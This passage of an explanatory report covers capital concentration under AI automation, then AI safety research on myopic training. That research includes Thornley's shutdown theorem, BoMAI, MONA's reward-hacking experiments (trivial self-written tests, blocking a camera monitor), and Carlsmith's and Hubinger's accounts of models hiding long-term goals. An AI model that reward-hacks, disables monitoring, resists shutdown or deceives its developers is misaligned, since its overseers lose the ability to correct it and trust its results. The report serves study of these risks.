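Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to people who start out richest, are most patient (or save as if they were), invest in the way that maximizes long-run growth, and are most willing and able to commit to doing all this. None of these conditions concerns what the owners want the money for, so their accumulation is goal-neutral.

Starting rich helps partly because large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. The essay reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. In an interview that Patel published in June 2026, Trammell was less worried about this and guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier.

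The investment rule on the list is close to the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, winning or losing the amount staked. Under the Kelly rule, the investor stakes 20 percent of their wealth each round, and their wealth grows by about 2 percent a round in the long run. Staking half their wealth gives a higher expected gain in each round, but their wealth almost certainly shrinks towards zero in the long run.

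Heirs may spend what their parents saved. Trammell and Patel expect more families to guard against this with trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly, though legislatures can limit such trusts, as the Accumulations Act did.

### Saving rates and discount rates

Trammell and Patel describe savers by the fraction of income they save. If one saver reinvests 90 percent of its income and another 80 percent, and both live entirely on investment returns, their wealth grows at 0.9r and 0.8r a year, where r is the annual return. The gap between these growth rates, 0.1r, rises with the return. If the first saver starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, it matches the other after ln(99)/(0.1r) years.

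| Return | Growth, saving 90% | Growth, saving 80% | Years until wealth is equal | Years for savers who discount at 1% and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 4% | 919 | 230 |
| 30% | 27% | 24% | 153 | 230 |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 46 | 230 |

The last column repeats the earlier result for savers with logarithmic utility, who spend the same fraction of their wealth at any return. Two savers who each reinvest a fixed fraction of their income spend 0.5 and 1 percent of their wealth at a 5 percent return, but 3 and 6 percent at a 30 percent return. The return therefore matters only if the less thrifty saver spends more of its wealth as returns rise.

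The 90 and 80 percent savers could be equally patient. Ramsey found that a saver that does not discount saves a share 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Even if neither saver discounts, saving rates of 90 and 80 percent could reflect θ = 1.11 and θ = 1.25.

Trammell similarly argues in the interview that someone who never feels they have enough capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, will save more than someone who does, and will own most of the wealth in the long run. In the growth formula (r−ρ)/θ, this trait corresponds to a low θ, which matters more than patience when returns are high. At a 30 percent return, a saver with a discount rate of 3 percent and θ = 1 increases their wealth by 27 percent a year, compared with 14.5 percent for a more patient saver with a discount rate of 1 percent and θ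 = 2.

Saving more still takes a long time to make up for a small initial share of wealth. After thirty years at a 30 percent return, the 90 percent saver's share would have risen from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. By the time it caught up, its wealth would have grown about 10^18-fold, which is implausible unless the economy expands far beyond Earth. A large investor who saves 80 percent could also keep pace indefinitely by earning a return one-eighth higher, for example 33.75 percent instead of 30 percent.

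### Taxes and spending floors

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably a global one. A flat tax of half of all capital income would only double the 153 years, because it halves both savers' growth rates. An 11 percent tax on only the 90 percent saver's income would make the two growth rates equal at any rate of return.

They especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. People seem to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would.

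A third option is a minimum spending rate, like the 5 percent of assets that US foundations generally have to spend each year. Trammell and Patel think 5 percent would be close to meaningless in an automated economy because returns would be many times higher. That depends on how people decide how much to save. If they save a fixed fraction of income, they may already spend more than the minimum. At a 100 percent return, those who save 90 and 80 percent spend 10 and 20 percent of their wealth each year. But savers who discount the future at 1 and 3 percent a year would both have to raise their spending to 5 percent of their wealth, so the more patient one would stop gaining on the other.

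All three remedies discourage saving, which would do more harm in an automated economy than it does now. Growth today comes mainly from better technology, but once capital can produce more capital on its own, a lower saving rate means permanently slower growth. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. Taxing land and other natural resources would not slow growth, but they estimate that these provide only about 5 percent of world income, too little to fund large transfers.

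Capital can also move to countries that tax it less. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, but within a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories also do not need a skilled local workforce, and could operate in international waters or in space. A country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, leaving nobody able to punish it for undercutting a global tax.

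*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares taxing capital income to pay everyone a basic income with giving everyone a stake in the capital. Both policies lead to the same after-tax distribution of income. However, the basic income has to rise with total capital income, and owners would have reason to lobby against the increases, hide their capital or move it abroad. Giving people ownership leaves less to renegotiate each year.

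Another option is to tax automation itself. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to prevent automation protects exposed workers' wages but reduces total consumption by 15 percent and the capital stock by 39 percent. In another scenario, automation without such a tax raises total consumption, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without automation.

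### Whether returns stay high enough

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes that capital's share of income will reach 100 percent. He argues that this would require either that labor become worthless or that capital grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always exceeds what savers demand for waiting plus what the machine loses in value each year. If savers want 3 percent and AI hardware loses 30 percent a year because newer models replace it, each machine must earn more than 33 percent of its price every year, however many machines there already are. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes them obsolete sooner, which raises the return they must earn.

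If returns fall below 33 percent a year, accumulation stops with capital's share at perhaps 70 or 80 percent. This is the break-even condition from the start of this report, applied to a whole economy. A machine that pays for itself in less than three years would exceed that return, so the dispute is about how fast robots could build more robots and whether land, energy or anything else would slow this down.

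Albrecht also argues that capital taxes would hurt workers for as long as wages matter. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax requires capital to earn 8 percent before tax. Owners then build fewer machines, and wages fall because workers have less to work with. A worldwide tax would have the same effect, since people could still avoid it by spending their money instead of saving it.

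This argument is about how income divides between workers and owners, which Albrecht acknowledges is a simplified way to think about inequality. It doesn't settle how capital is divided among the owners. In Becker's model accumulation also stops, yet the most patient household ends up with all the capital. So if accumulation has the limit Albrecht argues for, wages last longer, but more patient households still have an advantage.

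Trammell and Patel added several notes to the essay in early January 2026. In one, they respond to the suggestion that governments should tax consumption instead of capital. They agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, need not discourage saving. But they argue that if large investors earn higher returns, wealth would still become completely concentrated, so people who care about the power that comes with wealth need a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes. In another note, they define full automation as a state in which machines could produce every good or a close substitute and capital is abundant. Albrecht doubts whether capital would ever become that abundant.

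### Whether people keep wanting more capital

People might also spend their growing wealth on things that only other people can provide, such as live performances. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's follow-up to the essay, shows how this could keep wages high. Suppose a person's utility from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

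Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of utility, and human services at most 1. Yet if the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods (K) grows, the value of each machine-made good falls faster than K rises. Labor's share of spending therefore rises from about 12 percent when K is 2 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

Trammell still expects labor's share to fall towards zero, for three reasons. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons and advertising, may stay valuable however many there are, because people use them to compete with one another. Inventors may keep producing new kinds of goods. Some people may always want more capital, such as a philanthropist who would use each extra unit to create another happy artificial mind. Once capital can reproduce without workers, one such person could in principle raise capital's share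 to 100 percent by saving while everyone else spends.

In the interview, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubted that many people are like this. Rich industrialists have historically made fortunes and then spent them, often to win admiration. Trammell replied that a few people already seem to want unlimited wealth, but they haven't taken over the economy, because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas accepted that a handful of exceptions might be enough if wealth became very concentrated. The history of Franklin's and Thellusson's money only partly supports Trammell's explanation, since much of the shortfall came from poor returns, lawsuits and mismanagement rather than spending.

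### Whether people would still own the capital

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks that several unstated premises are unlikely to hold. Those premises are that people go on owning the capital and keep control of the important decisions, and that governments respect property rights indefinitely and at any scale. If AI systems can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, since the best returns would go to systems that someone had instructed to seek them.

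If each fortune in the saving examples has a 1 percent chance a year of being confiscated or otherwise lost, it has about a 22 percent chance of lasting the 153 years that the 90 percent saver needs to catch up at a 30 percent return, and about a 10 percent chance of lasting 230 years. At a 100 percent return, the saver needs only 46 years, and the fortune has a 63 percent chance of lasting that long. High returns therefore make patient accumulation less dependent on stable property rights, if the saver's advantage comes from saving a larger share of income.

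Mowshowitz also objects to the remedies, arguing that an inheritance tax would raise little if rich people stopped dying. A spending floor would cause enormous waste, and defining what counts as spending would be hard. Mowshowitz doubts that unequal wealth is a problem in itself when a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, and considers the power that wealth brings a better reason for concern. Trammell and Patel share that concern but think democracies could survive automation. They also think taxing capital would then be easier to justify, because owners would no longer need large rewards for hard work.

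### Racing to be rich before automation arrives

If wealth at the time of automation decides who owns the future, people have reason to start saving before it arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labor at an unknown date. After that date, productivity grows at 30 percent a year instead of 1.8, and the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI workers. Each household's share of them is proportional to

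(k/K)^λ

where k is the household's capital on the date AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and λ sets how much wealth matters. If λ = 0, every household gets the same share. If λ = 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI workers, permanently.

Capital offers its usual return plus a claim on future labor income, which is 64 percent of output in the model. Bonds offer no such claim, so people would hold them instead of capital only at a higher interest rate. Maresca calculates the rates for two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast gives more weight to the next few years.

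| Forecast | Interest rate | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% | 15.44% |

When λ = 1, households at first save about 80 percent of output. When λ = 0, they consume more than they produce for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme and expects real households to respond less. All the households start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so nobody gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household has reason to save more but all would be better off if they agreed not to.

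The race depends on patience, even though every household in the model discounts at the same rate. A claim on AI workers pays out in every later year, and Maresca assumes that households value each year's utility at 99 percent of the previous year's. The weights on later years in the formula for the extra value of capital therefore add up to 99. If households valued each year at 90 percent of the one before, the weights would add up to 9, and the same claim would be worth one-eleventh as much.

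In a comment on *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, Matthew Barnett objected that the model treats the supply of AI labor as fixed. He argued that household savings would help pay for data centers and bring advanced AI sooner, so saving a lot need not be collectively self-defeating. Maresca agreed that the model misses this link but argued that households' race to save also matters, and made no strong claim about whether households would be worse off overall.

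Barnett's objection also affects the interest rates. If anyone with savings can build more AI workers after the arrival date, as in Trammell and Patel's economy, being rich on that date brings no special allocation, and the premium on capital should shrink. Households without savings by then would still be at a disadvantage, because they would have little or no wage income to save.

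## Agents trained to be short-sighted

The households in Maresca's model cannot choose how much they value the future, but AI developers can choose how much an action's later consequences count towards its reward in training. Some researchers have proposed keeping this time horizon short. An agent that gains nothing from later outcomes has no reason to build up resources for them or to protect itself from shutdown.

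A short horizon could also limit reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), calls reward hacking multi-step if it involves at least two steps that are necessary for the high reward but not enough on their own. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own code can write easy ones and then pass them. The easy tests are like an investment, because they earn nothing extra until the agent writes the code.

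Humans may not notice such plans, since reinforcement learning can find strategies that experts don't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. Go has an exact rule for who wins, so a move that leads to a win is good even if it baffles experts, but if the reward only approximates what the designers want, a baffling plan that scores well could be either brilliant or harmful.

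Short horizons have drawbacks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, by constructing an example, that a short-sighted agent can be optimal without learning how its actions affect the world. Agents that pursue goals with several stages do need to learn this. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a language-model agent trained with a horizon of 5 steps learned quickly but soon overfitted, and its performance fell. With a horizon of 20 steps, the agent learned more slowly, partly because it was hard to work out which steps had led to the reward, but it eventually became more robust. Developers generally want agents that can handle long tasks, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, covers many methods for training them on rare and delayed rewards.

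### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it more willing to interfere with its own shutdown. Ideally, an agent with a shutdown button would shut down when someone presses it, not try to influence whether anyone does, and otherwise pursue its goal competently. Thornley's Third Theorem shows how these aims conflict when the agent can give something up now to affect the button later.

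Suppose the agent's goal is to discover facts, and its work ends after two steps even if nobody shuts it down. We can list the number of facts it finds at each step, writing "shutdown" for the second step if someone presses the button before then. ⟨50, 0⟩ means it finds 50 facts and then none, and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ means it finds 50 and then someone turns it off.

Thornley thinks that an agent must prefer ⟨0, 101⟩ to ⟨50, 0⟩ to be even minimally useful. If the agent cares only about facts, it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it prefers ⟨0, 101⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. If it could keep the shutdown button unpressed by spending all its first-step resources, it would give up 50 facts to do so.

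An agent with discount factor γ values 101 facts at the next step as much as 101γ facts now, so it gives up 50 facts now to get them if γ is above about 0.495. It would give up as many as 99 facts at γ = 0.99, but only 10 at γ = 0.1 and none at γ = 0.

This agent minds shutdown only because it can't find facts afterwards. The theorem also covers agents that like or dislike shutdown for other reasons, as long as they have some patience. Suppose an agent prefers ⟨40, 122⟩ to ⟨50, 101⟩, and ⟨50, 101⟩ to ⟨60, 80⟩, so that it will give up 10 facts now for 21 more later. What it does about the button depends on how it compares ⟨50, 101⟩ with ⟨50, shutdown⟩:

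- If it prefers ⟨50, 101⟩, it also prefers ⟨40, 122⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 10 facts to prevent shutdown.
- If it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩, it also prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨60, 80⟩, so it will give up 10 facts to bring shutdown about.
- If it is indifferent, both of these preferences follow, and it will pay to prevent shutdown when its prospects are slightly better and to cause it when they are slightly worse.

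The same reasoning holds for any numbers that make the agent patient, and a more patient agent will give up more for the same later gain.

The theorem concerns preferences, and an agent can act on them only if it can influence the button without giving up more than it is willing to. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but people would have to ensure that tampering requires a larger sacrifice than the agent will accept. At γ = 0.1, the agent that cares only about facts will give up 10 facts to save 101, and nearly 1,000 to save 10,000. Discounting limits what the agent will give up as a share of what it stands to lose, so tampering has to require a larger sacrifice when more is at stake.

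The proof does not show that useful agents must be patient. Thornley argues that an agent with no patience would always maximize what it achieves at the next step. Each action starts a new step, so steps are usually short, and the agent would seem to be "flailing wildly". This argument is weaker if each action is a large piece of work, such as writing a whole report. It also assumes that the agent must supply the foresight itself.

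An agent might escape the theorem by violating one of its other assumptions, such as the assumption that the agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on which other options it has. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed an agent that violates this assumption because its goal adjusts so that it is always indifferent to the shutdown button. Nate Soares and colleagues found several reasons such agents still could not be reliably shut down.

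Thornley is exploring agents that violate completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Without completeness, an agent could have no preference between ⟨50, 101⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, and also none between ⟨40, 122⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, even though it prefers ⟨40, 122⟩ to ⟨50, 101⟩. The chain of preferences in the proof then no longer holds, and the agent need not be willing to give up 10 facts to avoid shutdown.

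Developers could also train the agent to be averse to tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the aversion was general or strong enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that came up in training, and a patient agent would be willing to make sacrifices to find new ones.

### A boxed agent with a fixed end date

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, made an early attempt to design a capable agent with no reason to seek power. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) maximizes only the reward for its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. The agent can therefore affect the outside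 world only after its rewards for the episode are fixed, so gaining power outside the room can't raise them.

BoMAI gives every step of an episode equal weight, so it isn't impatient within the episode. Its horizon is finite, and the room ensures that the benefits of any outside investment would arrive too late. Without the room, a capable enough agent might gain control of its reward before the episode ended.

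The argument works only if the agent has the right beliefs. It might suspect, for example, that its real reward is a number in the computer's memory, which the operator could be tricked into changing later. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. Assuming that the dangerous models need more memory than an accurate harmless one, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the same design as an exception to instrumental convergence.

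### How MONA separates foresight from optimization

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that works with existing language models and needs no sealed room. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA favours the action that maximizes

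r₀ + A

where A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will improve later prospects. This amounts to setting γ = 0 and adding the forecast to the immediate reward. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but the forecast must not use what actually happens after the action.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper identifies what each kind of agent has reason to control. The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has reason to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it maximizes. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after it, and so on. Every state also affects a reward, so the agent has reason to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the chains end at the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has reason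 to control only these and the state its action produces.

An agent trained with MONA still has reason to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well. It may also cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

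A one-step horizon does not reduce performance if the overseer's forecasts are good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if A equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect. If A instead equals what some expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and may do better. Such an agent could be useful in Thornley's sense without being patient itself, because the overseer would provide the foresight.

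### What the experiments found

The test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and 1,149 programming problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. A frozen copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. Both credited the test-writing step with the score for the tests, but only ordinary training also credited it with the reward for the code. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

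After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better code, but the ordinary version's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA version sorted the list. Returning the input saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty strengthened the hacking.

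Over ten runs of each method, the model earned more measured reward with ordinary training but did better with MONA on separate high-quality tests that it had not written. The model tried the hack during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. In another two-step task, on loan applications, ordinary training led the model to use information it should have ignored, and MONA did not.

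Farquhar and colleagues tested longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the second box always adds more than the extra steps subtract, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has reason to block the camera.

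The researchers computed the agent's behaviour for different planning horizons. The approval came from a policy that did the task as intended, with varying amounts of random error added. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, and longer horizons made blocking more common. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it could do well at some horizon without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without doing so. Developers of real systems would rarely know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a horizon cautiously.

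The researchers also trained neural networks on the grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from DeepMind's released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. After training with MONA, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. That agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one that started from scratch.

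### The overseer's patience replaces the agent's

If MONA works as designed, whether the agent accumulates resources depends on the overseer's view of the future. With the earlier resource that doubles in ten steps, for example, the agent keeps its unit only if the approval for waiting exceeds the reward of 1 it would earn by using the unit now. The break-even γ of 0.933 therefore applies to the overseer's discounting, not the agent's.

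An overseer who didn't know the resource could grow would see no benefit in waiting. The agent would then use the resource even if it could predict the growth itself. Training therefore rewards gathering resources only when the overseer judges it useful. This removes the incentive for hidden accumulation, but an overseer who approves of gathering resources for almost any task can still train an agent to do what instrumental convergence predicts.

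Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column of the table applies their reasoning to resources.

| Source of approval | When training rewards gathering a resource |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines completing the task personally | The overseer would know how to use it |
| The overseer predicts how useful the agent's action will be | The overseer can see why it helps |
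| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, predicts the result | The forecaster expects it to pay off, even if the overseer can't see why |
| The overseer completes the task in a simulation | It raises the overseer's score, perhaps in ways the overseer doesn't notice |
| The agent completes the task in a simulation | It raises the simulated reward |
| The overseer waits for the actual result | It raises the actual reward, as in ordinary training |

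In one of the language-model tasks, the researchers tested approval that depends on outcomes. After each action, a frozen copy of the model completed the task, and its result served as the approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy's decisions.

This is a problem for developers who want accurate scores for individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* describes a method that bases these scores on a guided search and a further check, because models trained without them tend to score plausible-looking steps above correct ones. But the more the scores depend on results, the more reason an agent has to influence those results, including in unintended ways.

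Heath tested approval from a trained model, which is closer to what developers could use in practice than the exact forecasts in the grid. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
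| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

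Farquhar and colleagues also write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with it. An agent trained this way would similarly pass up an investment if no overseer could foresee its value. In January 2025, the researchers preferred closer monitoring for existing systems and intended MONA for much more capable ones, whose plans people could not reliably check.

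A compromise is to let the agent optimize for rewards over the next few steps and use approval for everything later. Such an agent would have reason to make investments that increase its reward within those steps. But planning slightly further ahead doesn't always help. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91.

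### Whether short-sighted training produces a short-sighted agent

Theorem 3.1 concerns what training rewards, but a trained system may have goals that training never rewarded directly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't guarantee an agent free of multi-step hacks. For instance, a language model trained only to predict the next word can still write coherent paragraphs. Thornley's suggestion of training impatient agents has the same limitation.

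Farquhar and colleagues tested agents on the same kinds of task the agents had been trained on. The results show that MONA stops reinforcing certain plans, but they do not show how an agent would treat a long-term opportunity in a new setting.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes how training on short episodes could produce long-term goals. Suppose a company wants a model to maximize its profit over several years. It can't wait years to reward each action, so it rewards actions that seem likely to raise later profit. MONA's approval works in much the same way. If the training succeeds, the model may come to care about the later profit itself. How far ahead it looks then depends on the evaluators' forecasts, not the length of the episode.

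Such a model would have its own reason to accumulate resources, even after deployment, when no overseer is scoring its actions. Carlsmith adds that evaluators who never see the long-term results may not be able to tell which long-term goal they are instilling. A model that wants the company to succeed in three years might look the same in training as one that would also cause serious harm to others.

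Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect short-sightedness. Training can't directly punish a model for ignoring events after the episode, but it does punish one that openly gives up reward during the episode to influence them. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, partly because they give a model more practice at reasoning about distant consequences.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post, points out that a model that wants reward for its own sake may think of itself as every copy that shares its weights, and so care about the reward that other copies receive in other episodes. Training discourages this when episodes affect one another, because a model that helps another copy then lowers its own reward in the current episode. If episodes are isolated, training may do little to discourage it.

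The post tentatively estimates a 55 percent chance that reward-seeking models in the near future will care only about the current episode. It gives a 25 percent chance that they will look beyond the episode and hide this to avoid being retrained, and a 20 percent chance that they will look beyond it without hiding it. The 55 percent applies only to models that seek reward, so it is not an estimate of how likely short-sighted training is to produce a short-sighted system.

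Even an agent that cares only about the present might act as if it were patient. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post by Evan Hubinger and a co-author, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if it expects its counterparts in other episodes to reason as it does, it may compare the result if they all press (−9 each) with the result if none do (0 each), and would then not press.

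Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button costs 10 points in every episode after the thousandth. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that point expects to lose more than it gains, so it doesn't press. Hubinger and his co-author worry that an agent unsure whether it is still in training might deceive its developers for similar reasons. They suggest looking for decision rules that would make an agent ignore such considerations.

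Developers can also select for patience without meaning to. Suppose a company trains many versions of a model on immediate rewards only (a horizon of one step), and every few months keeps the versions that have earned the most in total. Training gives no version a reason to invest, but versions that happen to invest early will tend to have earned more when the company compares them, so repeated selection favours patience.

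## Measured patience of language models

Because training settings don't determine how patient a trained model will be, researchers have tried to measure patience directly. They ask language models to choose between money now and more money later, and put them in charge of simulated businesses.

### From choices to a discount curve

The usual test offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and raises the later sum until the person or model switches to it. If the switch from $100 now comes at $110 in a year, a dollar a year away is worth about 91 cents today. Repeating the test at several delays gives a discount curve. With a constant discount rate ρ, the curve is e^(−ρt), with t in years, and with hyperbolic discounting it is 1/(1+kt). The hyperbolic discount rate at delay t is k/(1+kt), which starts at k and falls as the delay grows.

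Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model scale, though the researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. They concluded that larger models put considerable weight on the future, because hyperbolic curves flatten at long delays. But a curve that flattens can still discount the future steeply. With a discount parameter of k = 1 per year, a hyperbolic curve halves the value of a sum in the first year and gives every date in the next ninety years less weight than a constant rate of 5 percent does.

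The same study scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with each model's preferences. Whatever their general ability, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion. More capable models tended to disfavour power that depended on physical force, with some exceptions. The study compared both discounting and attitudes to power with general ability, but not with each other, so the results don't show whether patient models value power more. The models date from early 2025 or before.

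### Choosing for a user

*EconEvals* (2025), in a version with data up to January 2026, asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. Each model answered every question twenty times, half of them with the options in reverse order. The study found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

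| Model | All delays | 1 month | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the data can still be used to fit a discount curve. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's annual discount rates were 24.8 percent for one month, 12.4 for six months, 12.0 for a year and 9.0 for five years. If these rates compound continuously, the sum it treated as equal to $100 now was 100 × e^0.12, or about $113, at one year and 100 × e^0.45, or about $157, at five years. On a hyperbolic curve the sum is 100 × (1+kt), so the one-year answer implies k = 0.127 and the five-year answer k = 0.114. The table uses k = 0.12.

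| Delay | Sum equal to $100 now | Constant 12% | Constant 9% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $102 | $101 | $101 | $101 |
| 6 months | $106 | $106 | $105 | $106 |
| 1 year | $113 | $113 | $109 | $112 |
| 5 years | $157 | $182 | $157 | $160 |

A constant discount rate can match the answers for delays of up to a year or the five-year answer, but not both. The hyperbolic curve comes close to every answer except the one for one month, which is a dollar higher than any curve predicts. *EconEvals* suggests that a fixed cost of waiting might explain this. In one trial the model took $100 now over $105 in a month, partly because the extra $5 was not worth the trouble of tracking a future payment. A constant rate of 4.9 percent matches GPT-5's answers to within about 20 cents at every delay, so they need no such adjustment.

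Rates near 5 percent may be weak evidence of how impatient a model is. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5 percent should take any later sum that pays more than that, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it and spend the money today. If a model applies this rule, its choices show what it takes the going interest rate to be, so the test measures r in the break-even condition r > ρ and leaves ρ unknown. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) similarly suggests that newer models' apparent indifference to risk may come from applying an expected-value rule.

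Giving the user one of 36 names in the prompt had no significant effect on the models' choices, and differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in rates. The models could also apply a rate other than their default. When the prompt specified the interest rate the user wanted applied, the 15 models tested chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time.

### Different tests, different rates

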